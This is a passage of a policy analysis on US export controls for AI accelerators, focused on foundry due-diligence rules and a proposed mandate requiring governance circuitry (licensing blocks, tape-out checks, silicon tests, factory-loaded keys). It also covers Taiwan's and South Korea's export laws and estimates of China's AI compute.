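A knowledge standard also gives a foundry some reason to avoid learning what a customer's chip does. Deliberate ignorance is no defence, but it is hard to prove, and a contract that forbids the foundry to analyse the customer's design gives it an innocent explanation for not knowing. The presumption in the Foundry Due Diligence Rule largely removes this problem, because BIS only has to show that the foundry lacked a permitted ground for clearing the chip.

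Hidden ownership makes a rule harder to apply. Under the current wording of the requirement for companies with a Chinese parent, a foundry could be liable for supplying a Taiwanese front company even if the front had completely deceived it. In practice, BIS considers what a company knew and its compliance programme when it decides on a penalty, so careful ownership checks would still help the foundry.

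Under the new control on remote access, Morrison Foerster explains, an exporter needs a licence only if it knows, at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP in total to companies that are based in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose owners are. That is about 760 H100s, so a fairly small data centre could exceed it. If the data centre later takes on a Chinese customer, the duty to get a licence falls on its owner or operator, or on whoever transfers the chips. The foundry doesn't become liable for chips it shipped before it could have known about that customer, but it would have to reconsider before sending more.

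### Chips that stay in the United States

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main legal basis for BIS's rules. It authorises the agency to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers, according to BIS's notice on affiliates of listed companies. In-country transfers count only if they happen within a foreign country. If a factory in Arizona makes an accelerator and a data centre in Texas uses it, there is no export, reexport or in-country transfer to regulate.

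Remote use of a chip doesn't necessarily create an export either. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The November 2026 rule narrows that position by requiring a licence for chips sent to certain data centres. If a chip never leaves the country, BIS still has no shipment to license.

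Production routes make the gap more complicated:

- **Made in Taiwan, used in the United States.** The finished chip is neither leaving the United States nor moving between two foreign countries. But if an American designer sent the layout file to Taiwan, that was an export of technology, and BIS could probably attach conditions to it.
- **Made in Arizona, packaged in Taiwan.** The wafers leave the United States, so BIS can regulate the shipment.
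- **Designed, made, packaged and used in the United States.** BIS has nothing to regulate under its export powers.

The third route is still uncommon for leading accelerators because most advanced packaging is in Asia. TSMC and the packaging company Amkor both plan to do more of it in Arizona, so the gap will probably grow.

This gap is tolerable if the aim is to stop diversion to China, because smuggling a chip out of the United States is an export and the existing rules apply to it. The gap would be a serious problem for a rule requiring governance circuitry in every accelerator, because American data centres are the largest market for these chips and many would be exempt.

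Congress could close the gap with a law that applies to manufacture or sale inside the United States. Without one, the government could make governance circuitry a condition of its chip purchases or of future factory subsidies, but neither condition would bind companies that don't want the government's money. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct some industrial production, might support a reporting requirement, but using it to dictate the circuits in commercial chips would invite a lawsuit.

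BIS can forbid a foundry, even one abroad, from shipping a chip, but not from making it. This is a small weakness in practice, because few foundries would spend three months processing wafers they couldn't deliver.

### What Taiwan and South Korea add

Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own blacklist in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need government permission to do business with them. Unauthorised sales of AI chips to other Chinese customers were still not a crime in Taiwan a year later, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). Prosecutors therefore had to use another offence, falsifying documents, when the authorities made their first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers in May 2026. The authorities suspected the group had already sent at least one batch of servers to Hong Kong through Japan.

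In October 2026 Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed a plan to add AI servers and advanced chips to the list of controlled exports. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports that smuggling them would carry up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both. Kung linked the measures to commitments in a trade agreement that cut US tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, says the aim is to align Taiwan's regulations with the foreign direct product rule. The ministry was still drafting the measures in early December, according to 商傳媒's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026).

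The fine would hardly deter anyone involved in an order like Sophgo's, since it is about 0.02 per cent of $500 million, but prison might. Taiwan and the United States have no extradition treaty, so American prosecutors can charge someone in Taipei but, unlike Taiwanese prosecutors, can't count on bringing them to court.

How much the plan helps with foundry orders will depend on details Taiwan has not settled. Taipei Times cites a person familiar with the talks who expects controls on chips above a certain processing power. If Taiwan adopts a threshold without the American presumption, its prosecutors may have to prove how fast a chip is, the problem the US rule was meant to avoid. An export law also may not cover TSMC's delivery to a Taiwanese front company, because the chips are still in Taiwan. It would cover the front company's later shipment to China, so the people behind the company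 would risk prison, but only if somebody discovered the shipment.

South Korea appears to add less. Its export law mainly follows lists that the big exporting countries have agreed on, which have no equivalent of class 3A090. South Korea also protects chip technology from theft, but that doesn't stop a foundry from selling chips to the wrong customer. The effective control on a chip from Samsung's foundry is therefore mostly American.

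Samsung joined TSMC in pausing some Chinese orders within days of the November rule. The pause didn't cover every chip for those customers, and its size is unknown, as 박 notes. Still, the pause is good evidence that a foundry will act on a US rule without waiting for its own government to pass a similar one.

### How far the lever can be trusted

A foundry that defies the United States risks more than a fine, and the fine is probably not its largest risk. TSMC gets roughly three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers, is building factories in Arizona, and needs American machines, spare parts and software to keep its lines running. Samsung is building an advanced factory in Texas and needs US permission to bring American equipment into its memory factory in Xi'an, China. Unlike a shell company, which can disappear after one order, a foundry has factories worth tens of billions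 of dollars to protect.

One risk is that the arrangement depends on two governments with their own interests. In 2025 Taiwan restricted chip exports to South Africa in a diplomatic dispute and reversed the decision two days later. Its foreign minister then said that Taiwan did not want to weaponise semiconductors. China can also put pressure on Taiwanese companies. Chinese rules from April 2026 provide for retaliation against foreign sanctions. 商傳媒 quotes Wu Chia-hsun, a researcher at Taiwan's Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, warning that Taiwanese engineers stationed in China could face enforcement action or be unable to leave. TSMC has such staff, since it runs a factory in Nanjing.

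In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new chip licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Such threats probably work better on a government that wants a trade deal than on one that feels it has already conceded too much. Taiwan or South Korea could weaken the rule without openly defying Washington. Their officials could be slow to help with ownership records, site visits and prosecutions, which BIS can't easily handle without them.

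BIS is also small. In 2025 it had somewhat fewer than 600 employees and a budget of around $190 million, about as much as TSMC now takes in every ten hours. Its staff handle licences and investigations for everything from machine tools to aircraft parts, and only about a dozen of its export control officers worked abroad. BIS's press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS may therefore have had limited influence over how much enforcement work the rule created.

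BIS's shortage of staff is a reason to prefer foundry-level rules to most alternatives. The agency can't follow millions of accelerators through resellers and data centres, but it could keep a few people permanently assigned to each of three foundries. The November amendment uses that advantage poorly, because staff who review licences for Chinese phone chips have less time to investigate new designers whose funding is unexplained. 박 reports that an industry source told the Financial Times the United States would probably approve phone chips, but that delays could still disrupt production considerably. Standing approvals for well-known phone chips would help both BIS and the manufacturers.

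The slowest threat to the foreign direct product rule is that foundries could stop using American technology. Each extension of the rule makes a factory without US tools more attractive, and Japanese and European companies already make some of the alternatives. But a foundry that replaced most of its American machines would still be bound by the rule if one essential machine remained. Even ASML, the Dutch company that is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, makes the light sources for those machines in San Diego. A foundry would also have to persuade its customers to give up American design software, or accept that chips designed with it could still fall under the rule.

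TSMC has little reason to replace its US equipment while American companies buy most of its chips. Chinese foundries have strong reasons to do so, and had started long before the foundry rule. The danger that the controls help create a separate supply chain in China is therefore greater than the danger that TSMC leaves the American one.

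## Requiring governance circuitry before a foundry will make a chip

Under the present US rule, a foundry must determine who designed a chip and how powerful it might be. A circuitry mandate would also require the foundry to refuse to make any sufficiently powerful accelerator that lacked the required governance circuitry. No country appears to have such a law, and the closest bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, expressly excludes foundries.

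### Foundries and the Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026, almost a year after it was introduced, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The 2025 Senate text, published by the U.S. Congress, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June for the annual defence bill, is less strict. It allows a year, and Commerce could accept a trusted company's word that all its chips are accounted for.

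In Huizenga's version, too, the duty attaches to the product, including when it changes hands within a foreign country. Commerce would work out which companies have to provide the security mechanism. But nothing in the text directs Commerce to:

- apply the requirements to a company that fabricates a chip without also designing it
- require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware
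- require a mechanism that could hinder the chip's operation, such as a kill switch
- apply the requirements to chips in the United States

TSMC would therefore have no duty under the Act for its customers' chips, but Intel would have one for accelerators that it both designs and makes. Suppose an unknown Taiwanese designer orders accelerators from TSMC and collects them in Taiwan. The handover is a transfer within a foreign country, so the chips would need a mechanism. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule would still require TSMC to presume that the chips are controlled, but TSMC would not have to check that they have the mechanism.

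The exemption means Commerce isn't told to impose a foundry mandate, but it doesn't clearly bar the department from imposing one. Huizenga's text also preserves the department's other export powers, so BIS could perhaps impose a mandate under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A foundry that challenged the mandate in court would surely cite the exemption as evidence that Congress didn't want one.

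Two other provisions could affect foundries. To keep a record of where exported chips are, Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in manufacturing them. That information might expose an obscure designer that was ordering in bulk. Commerce could also require stronger mechanisms after a study due within two years of enactment, and would have up to two more years to do so. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first such requirement might not arrive until the end of 2030.

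Congressional leaders had not released the combined text of the defence package by 4 December 2026, according to Faisal, so the exemption could still change.

### Where the main proposals put the duty

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from operating without valid firmware and, where required, a current licence. CNAS points out that only a few allied countries would have to cooperate to get the module into all leading chips, which is also the main argument for a foundry rule. But its recommendations are for government agencies, allies and chip firms. It recommends that the US Commerce Department reward designers with promises of access to export markets, and does not propose that foundries turn away designers that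 decline.

RAND's 2024 working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* also looks mainly at what a designer could add. It considers whether products could be exempted from export controls if they use licences that expire or chips that can connect at high speed only to a fixed set of other chips.

The papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, come closer to a duty on foundries. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sets out the basic design, in which a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure checks how an AI chip is used. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask how rival countries could trust this design. They suggest a register of chip factories, with random inspections to check that no production line is making unregistered AI chips. At the factory that makes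 the guarantee processors, the equipment might be locked to the approved design, so that an international inspector would have to authorise any other.

That scheme assumes a treaty and resident inspectors. An ordinary commercial foundry would need a procedure that fits how it already takes orders. The one below is largely an inference from current foundry practice and the technical designs in these papers. It has four steps: a certified block in the design library, a check at tape-out, a test on working silicon, and keys that the factory loads into each chip.

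### A certified block in the design library

Foundries already offer customers libraries of ready-made circuits for each node, from single logic gates to memory arrays and high-speed connections. They could add a governance block to these libraries. The block's developers would submit the source design to an accredited laboratory, which would check that the block handles licences correctly and protects any secrets. The foundry or a specialist supplier would then turn the approved design into a fixed layout and make test chips to confirm that it works. It would have to repeat the layout and testing for every node, though only a handful of nodes matter for accelerators at any time.

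Everyone who uses the block has to trust its designers, the laboratory and whoever stores the layout. An error at this stage would be the most damaging kind, because every accelerator made with that version would contain it and the foundry couldn't correct it without new masks. That is a good reason to let outsiders examine the design. Aarne and Petrie recommend open-source components and cite OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for security circuits, as promising examples. They doubt that a government could simply require everyone to copy the security features of a leading commercial chip, since these are often integrated with the manufacturer's other proprietary systems.

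The block need not be large. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes one with fewer than 40,000 transistors. It generates a random number, and the authoriser, which might be a regulator, signs a licence for that number. If the signature is valid, the block adds to a usage allowance, which falls with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing the task the chip relies on it for. Petrie proposes putting thousands of these blocks on each chip. Ten thousand would take fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

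The time needed to add this circuitry is a more serious drawback than the silicon it uses. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to make such hardware secure enough. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, guess that adding new circuits to all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. They allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A mandate couldn't do much to shorten this, but it could stop one designer from gaining sales by waiting longer than the others.

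### A check at tape-out

At tape-out, the foundry would have the customer's layout file, the certified layout of the block and the designer's statement of what the block connects to. It could compare the shapes in the two layouts and reject the design if the block was missing or altered.

The foundry could do better than a comparison by inserting the full layout of the governance block itself at tape-out, which would give the designer no chance to alter it beforehand. Foundries often do this already with library circuits, because suppliers protect their secrets by giving designers only the outline of a block and the positions of its connections. The foundry's software would then confirm that nothing else overlaps the governance block, that it has power and a clock signal, and that its outputs lead to the places the designer listed. Most of these checks resemble ones that foundries already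 run on every design.

The check relies on the foundry's staff and software, but an auditor with the same files could repeat it. A mistaken rejection would be obvious and expensive, since the designer might lose its place in the production queue. Foundries could reduce that risk by checking draft layouts months earlier. A mistaken approval would be much harder to notice, because the chip would contain the right block and pass every comparison of shapes.

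After the first chips come back, designers often fix errors by replacing only the masks for some of the wiring. The foundry would have to repeat the check each time, because new wiring can change what the block controls even if the block itself is unchanged.

### Why finding the block isn't enough

A governance block restricts a chip only if the arithmetic units can't do useful work without it. The foundry can easily follow the wires out of the block, but the wires soon enter the designer's circuits, which determine whether a refused licence has any effect.

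An inspector checking a chip like Google's TPU v4 would need to know that a refusal reaches all 131,072 of its multipliers, in every mode in which the chip can run. Software can recover a list of gates and connections, called a netlist, from the layout, and the foundry can recognise the gates because it often supplied them. But a netlist for billions of transistors doesn't show which signal means "licence valid", what the different modes are for or which ones a user can reach. That information is in the engineers' original source description, which names the signals and divides the circuit into parts with known purposes. The designer normally keeps this description rather than giving it to the foundry.

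Legitimate designs also contain paths around the block, which makes inspection harder. For example, engineers need to run the arithmetic units during manufacturing tests, before the chip has a licence. An inspector therefore can't treat every such path as a sign of fraud, and has to judge whether it stays available after the chip is sold.

The most thorough answer is to make the designer show its source description to an accredited laboratory. Assurance would then come from a chain of four comparisons:

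1. The laboratory shows, if possible by mathematical proof, that the arithmetic in the source description depends on a valid licence.
2. Standard software confirms that the netlist is logically equivalent to the source.
3. The foundry confirms that the layout matches the netlist.
4. A laboratory takes images of finished dies and confirms that they match the layout.

Chip designers already run the second and third comparisons in software to find their own mistakes. For the third, the foundry would need only the approved netlist and would not have to understand it. The first comparison is the difficult one, because somebody has to state the requirement precisely enough to cover the whole chip. Makers of chips for passports and bank cards already let accredited laboratories examine their designs in confidence. This is an encouraging precedent, although those chips are tiny compared with an accelerator.

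Petrie proposes another approach, which builds thousands of blocks into the chip. Each block does a small job that the chip needs, such as deciding which way a packet of data should go. Auditors check the layout to confirm that every route for computing or moving data passes through several blocks. Someone who wanted to use the chip without a licence would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits.

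This seems a strong defence against a later owner of the chip. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with about $1 billion that is trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips, and Petrie assumes that whoever placed the blocks wanted them to work. If the designer is the adversary, it chooses where the blocks go and how essential their jobs are. To catch a compromised design, Petrie proposes auditing it and imaging a sample of the finished chips, so whether this works again depends on how well the auditors understand the layout.

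A simpler check might cover only the connections at the edges of the die. Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", in which the guarantee processor sits directly on the accelerator's data path, so that nobody has to trust the accelerator's internal workings. A foundry rule could borrow this idea by requiring every high-speed connection that leaves the die to pass through a certified controller. The foundry would then have to account for a limited number of external connections instead of the whole interior. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so controlling their connections would do a lot to restrict training. It would do much less to restrict running finished models that fit on a single chip. Even so, foundries could probably start this version of the check soonest.

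### Research that distrusts the foundry

Most research on hidden or altered circuits addresses the opposite concern, that a factory outside the designer's control will tamper with the chip. The designer often works for the military, and the US Defense Department set up its Trusted Foundry Program for such customers. According to CSIS's *Trusted Chips*, 82 suppliers had accreditation under the program's successor in early 2024, and 16 of them could provide foundry services.

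A hardware Trojan is a circuit that someone has secretly added or changed. The usual way to find one is to compare the finished chip with a design known to be good. Puschner and colleagues tested this method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). One team made 40 small differences between layouts and real chips, and the other compared the layouts with electron microscope images of the chips and found 37. The three it missed were all on the most advanced chip, made at 28 nanometres, which is still far coarser than the nodes used for leading accelerators.

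Comparing a chip with its layout assumes that the layout can be trusted. If an untrusted designer includes an unwanted feature in the layout, the chip will contain it too and the two will match. The comparison still stops a designer and a corrupt foundry employee from showing the inspector one layout and manufacturing another.

Sampling also works differently against a designer's deception than against tampering with finished devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in every thousand. If somebody has tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent, and for 3,000 devices it rises to 95 per cent. These odds matter when only a few chips are bad. But a designer's deception is in the masks and therefore in every die, so an inspector could find it in the first die examined, or could examine a thousand and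 miss it every time because they don't know what to look for.

A smaller body of work fits the problem better because it deals with companies that buy ready-made design blocks from suppliers they don't fully trust, and so have no trusted version to compare them with. In 2013 Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan published FANCI, a method that searches a design for wires with suspiciously little influence on its output, which might be part of a hidden trigger. Other researchers soon built Trojans that it didn't flag. An inspector can use tools like this to decide where to look, but a clean result doesn't prove that a design is free of Trojans.

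In split manufacturing, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a second factory that the designer trusts adds the rest. The first foundry never sees the complete circuit, so it has trouble copying or sabotaging the design. The same arrangement could help a dishonest designer, because neither factory would see everything that the governance block connects to. A mandate should therefore require that one inspector receive the whole layout.

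A layout can reveal more about a chip than its owner expects, which is good news for inspectors. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri showed in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (2013) that the first foundry could correctly infer 96 per cent of the missing connections, because ordinary design software places related circuits in predictable ways. However, they used small test circuits whose designers weren't trying to mislead anyone.

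### A test on working silicon

Once the foundry has made dies, it can power them on and test them. It needs a few valid licences made for testing, some invalid ones and a program that exercises the arithmetic units. With Petrie's block, for instance, the foundry would check that the allowance is zero when the chip starts, that only a valid licence increases it, that work uses it up and that the arithmetic stops when none is left.

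Testing a chip gives direct evidence of how it functions, which comparing layouts cannot. But the designer normally writes the test program, so under a mandate it would be checking its own compliance. The regulator would have to supply the part that tests the governance block, and the designer would have to document its chip well enough for an outsider to run that test. Aarne and Petrie propose having someone other than the manufacturer test the guarantee processors, and sending chips to testing sites at random so that nobody could direct a bad batch to a site willing to pass it.

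A test on the wafer can catch bad dies before they leave the factory, but it is short and happens before the high-bandwidth memory is attached. After packaging, the chip can run realistic AI workloads, but by then it may be at a company the designer chose. Because all the dies come from the same masks, it makes sense to test a few packaged samples for weeks and check every die only briefly. Every die still needs the brief check because fuses can make one die behave differently from another.

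Foundries usually make a small first batch for the designer to try out before it orders in volume. A mandate could hold back volume production until samples from that batch passed the long test. If the samples failed, the designer could lose what it spent on masks, but no chips would have reached a customer.

A test shows only how a chip behaves under the conditions tested. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut emissions during them. The cars passed for years, until researchers measured their emissions on the road. An accelerator has vastly more possible states than a diesel engine, so a chip that passes could still behave differently in use. Testing and examining the source description compensate for each other's weaknesses fairly well, because an examiner who has seen the source knows which unusual conditions to test.

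### Keys loaded in the factory

Hardware metering began as a way for designers to count the chips a foundry made, because a dishonest foundry could run extra wafers and sell the chips itself. In *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (2007), Alkabani and Koushanfar proposed chips that start out locked. Tiny differences in manufacturing put each chip in its own starting state, and only the designer, who knows the full design, can work out the code that unlocks it. The foundry therefore has to ask the designer for a code for every chip it wants to sell.

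Under a mandate, a regulator or its contractor would issue the codes. The test machine would read an identifier from each die and send it to a secure server, which would check that the identifier was new, that the design was approved and that the customer had not exceeded its order. The server would then return a code, which the machine would write into one-time fuses on the die. Even an order as large as Sophgo's, roughly 400,000 dies a quarter, would need only about three codes a minute.

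In Alkabani and Koushanfar's scheme, the designer can always unlock the chips, so it wouldn't stop a designer who is evading the rule. The lock would have to depend on a secret that only the regulator's server holds. Even then, a die stays inactive without its key only if its designer built it that way, so key loading can't replace the earlier checks. It does add a count of the chips, a record of who ordered them and a way to stop supplying keys.

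That last ability could be valuable if chips were activated late in production. If Sophgo's dies had needed activation codes after packaging, at a site outside China, BIS could have told the server's operators to stop issuing codes when TSMC suspended the company. Dies not yet activated would then have been unusable, as long as the lock held. Activating the dies on the wafer would not have helped, because they would have left TSMC ready to use.

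The scheme depends on the people who run the server and the test machines, and above all on those who hold the master key. If the server broke down, deliveries would stop and everyone would notice at once, but someone who stole the master key might activate chips that never appeared in the register without anyone noticing. Petrie recommends keeping such keys in specialised secure hardware, with encrypted backups in several places, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use them.

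Petrie's own licensing block needs no secret on the chip, so a thief who took the chip apart would find nothing worth stealing. It contains only the authoriser's public key, which can be used to check licences but not to create them. The key is part of the wiring, and the foundry could confirm from the layout that it is the right one. Petrie suggests using different authorisation keys for different batches to limit the damage from a theft, but changing a hardwired key takes at least one new mask.

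Attestation and location verification need a secret, because the chip has to sign its own messages. The chip can generate the secret itself and release only the matching public key. The factory then records the public key in a register and vouches that it came from a genuine, tested chip, so an inspector has to worry more about false entries in the register than about stolen secrets.

### A separate security chip

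The governance circuits could also go on a second chip, which a packaging company or server maker would place beside the accelerator. The table compares this option with putting the circuits in a block on the accelerator die. It is based on Petrie and Aarne, who discuss both options, and on the production steps described earlier.

| | Block on the accelerator die | Separate security chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
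| Who adds it | Designer and foundry | Packaging company or server maker |
| Time to deploy | Probably years, with new masks for each design | Shorter, and some versions could fit existing accelerators |
| Outside audit | Hard if the circuits are spread across the die | Easier, as one small chip could serve many accelerators |
| Separation from the accelerator | Very difficult | Easier, unless a protective enclosure prevents it |
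| Dies diverted before packaging | Already contain the block | Contain no protection |

The last row matters most for a foundry rule. If the dies in Huawei's 910B left TSMC unpackaged, as TechInsights suspected, a packaging company working for Huawei is unlikely to have added a chip to restrict them. Petrie and Aarne point out that diversion is harder when the guarantee processor is on the same mask as the accelerator, because nobody can obtain one without the other.

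A separate security chip works better where the packaging company is trustworthy, so a mandate that relied on such a chip would have to ensure that bare dies went only to trustworthy companies. BIS could require foundries to send accelerator dies only to packaging companies on its approved list. It could also require those companies to fit the security chip and report how many dies they received.

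The two approaches can also be combined. The die would contain a small lock that opens only for signed messages from its partner chip, and the partner would handle licences, location checks and updates. A diverted die would be inactive, and engineers could improve the partner chip without changing the accelerator's masks. The foundry would still have to confirm that the lock controls the arithmetic units, but the lock could be simpler than a full governance block and change less often. This looks like a sensible compromise if regulators expect the governance functions to change, though the connection between the chips would need protection.

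### Likely objections from foundries and designers

Foundries have had little reason to comment on a mandate that nobody has formally proposed. Their likely objections must be inferred from their business interests and from criticism of the Chip Security Act.

Confidentiality would probably be the first concern. A designer's source description is among its most valuable possessions, and TSMC's customers compete with one another. An independent laboratory could examine the source and send the foundry only the approved netlist, which contains little that the foundry couldn't extract from the layout. But the laboratory would then hold the secrets of many rival companies and become an obvious target for spies. Examining the source at the designer's own offices, on computers without a network connection, would reduce that danger but slow the work.

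Foundries would also worry about liability. No foundry would want to guarantee that a customer's chip with tens of billions of transistors has no way around its governance block. A fairer rule would make the foundry responsible for carrying out specified checks properly, and the designer responsible for the truth of what it submits. But with its liability limited this way, a foundry would have little reason to do more than the required checks. A duty to report anything suspicious would help, and it would resemble foundries' existing duty to investigate red flags.

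The strongest objection is that a common block would let attackers use the same flaw against many chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress's Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that chips sold in the United States and allied countries would contain the same mechanism as the exported ones. An attacker who found a flaw might be able to locate chips in sensitive military or government systems, or even disable them. This criticism would apply more strongly to a block that every foundry had to include in every accelerator than it does to the Act.

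To guard against unknown flaws, Petrie proposes giving each chip several kinds of security block, using different cryptographic methods and, in some blocks, no cryptography. This makes a chip much harder to unlock, but it may not make it harder to sabotage. The chip needs all its essential parts to work, so a flaw that let an attacker cut off licences to one kind of block could be enough to stop it. Licences that last for days, as Petrie suggests, would at least give operators time to respond to a network failure or an attack on the licensing service.

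A regulator could avoid most of the sabotage risk by at first requiring only an attestation block, a circuit that can prove which chip it is in and support location checks but has no connection that could stop the chip's arithmetic. This would also make the foundry's job easier, because it would not need to show that the block controls every multiplier. But the regulator could not disable a stolen chip, and a buyer who didn't care about failing a location check could ignore it. That may be acceptable for chips in friendly countries, and the regulator could require more for shipments to riskier places.

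Customers outside the United States might suspect that an American block contained a back door. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that countries review or design the components together, justifying each choice, and that independent researchers be given randomly chosen devices to attack. These measures could satisfy Taiwan, South Korea and most of their customers. Chinese buyers would probably remain suspicious, which would help Chinese designers sell chips without the block.

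Small designers would have more reason than large ones to complain about cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that governance hardware could add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of a data centre without becoming a significant burden, or 5 per cent if regulations required it. A large company can spread the expense of certification over millions of chips, while a start-up might make only a few thousand. The start-up's chip may also be harder to certify. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the variety of chip designs as an unsolved problem, and a standard block designed for an accelerator like Nvidia's might not suit Cerebras's wafer-sized processor. Public money for the laboratories would help, as would an exemption for prototypes that never leave the designer's premises.

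## What a foundry rule cannot reach

A foundry rule covers only new chips from factories that obey it. Much of the computing power available to Chinese AI companies comes from other factories, from chips delivered years ago, or from chips that left TSMC on a lawful order. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90 per cent confidence range: 1.8 to 4.8 million), roughly a seventh of the world's stock. A second ChinaTalk estimate, which worked backwards from the needs of China's AI models, produced almost the same figure.

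An H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, so it makes Chinese chips look better than they are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's when Huawei's own engineers couldn't complete a training run.

### Chinese foundries

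SMIC makes most of China's advanced chips, and BIS is unlikely to persuade it to refuse Huawei. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories, and TrendForce reports that Hua Hong, a foundry that used to focus on older nodes, is moving into advanced production.

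SMIC doesn't publish its yield, but Tom's Hardware reports that it gets substantially fewer good dies from a wafer than TSMC does. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend made there takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged processor, compared with about three months for chips on similar nodes at TSMC.

Epoch AI illustrates the yield problem with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of those dies work, the same defect density would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies intact. This is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller in its latest accelerator, the Ascend 950. The 910C has two compute dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, one wafer would yield enough flawless dies for about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. Both figures would be higher if Huawei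 also used flawed dies with the damaged sections switched off.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips add up to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The table breaks the total down by chip, with the last column calculated from each chip's peak speed.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely memory | Compute dies | H100-equivalents |
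| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese, slower than HBM | SMIC | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | TSMC or SMIC | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | SMIC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | SMIC | 40,000 |

Other analysts put Huawei's output lower. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. Even Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's whole year is less than half of the 2 million H100-equivalents it estimates for shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

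Making this many chips would take surprisingly little of SMIC's capacity. At the yield in the illustration, and if one package in five fails, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s would need about 4,400 wafers a month, or 7 to 10 per cent of what Patel and colleagues think SMIC can process. Devoting all 60,000 wafers a month to the same chip would give about 7 million H100-equivalents a year, nearly a third of Nvidia's output. SMIC has other customers and won't do this, but the calculation suggests that something other than SMIC's wafer capacity is limiting Huawei's output.

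Equipment controls mainly limit how good SMIC's chips can be. They keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC has to print its finest layers in several passes on older machines, which is slow and adds defects. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at 5-to-7-nanometre-class processes until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and its next process should fit only about 20 per cent more. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) likewise finds that China still lags in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and leading-edge production.

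The controls do less to limit the number of wafers. According to Patel and colleagues, lithography machines good enough for 7-nanometre chips could still go to China in September 2025, even to some SMIC sites. They also found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new US controls six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese buyers time to order years' worth of machines.

### Dies and chips already delivered

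A foundry rule cannot recall chips that have already been sold. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents legally from foreign companies, mainly Nvidia. Nearly half came from the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to meet US limits and sold in China until April 2025.

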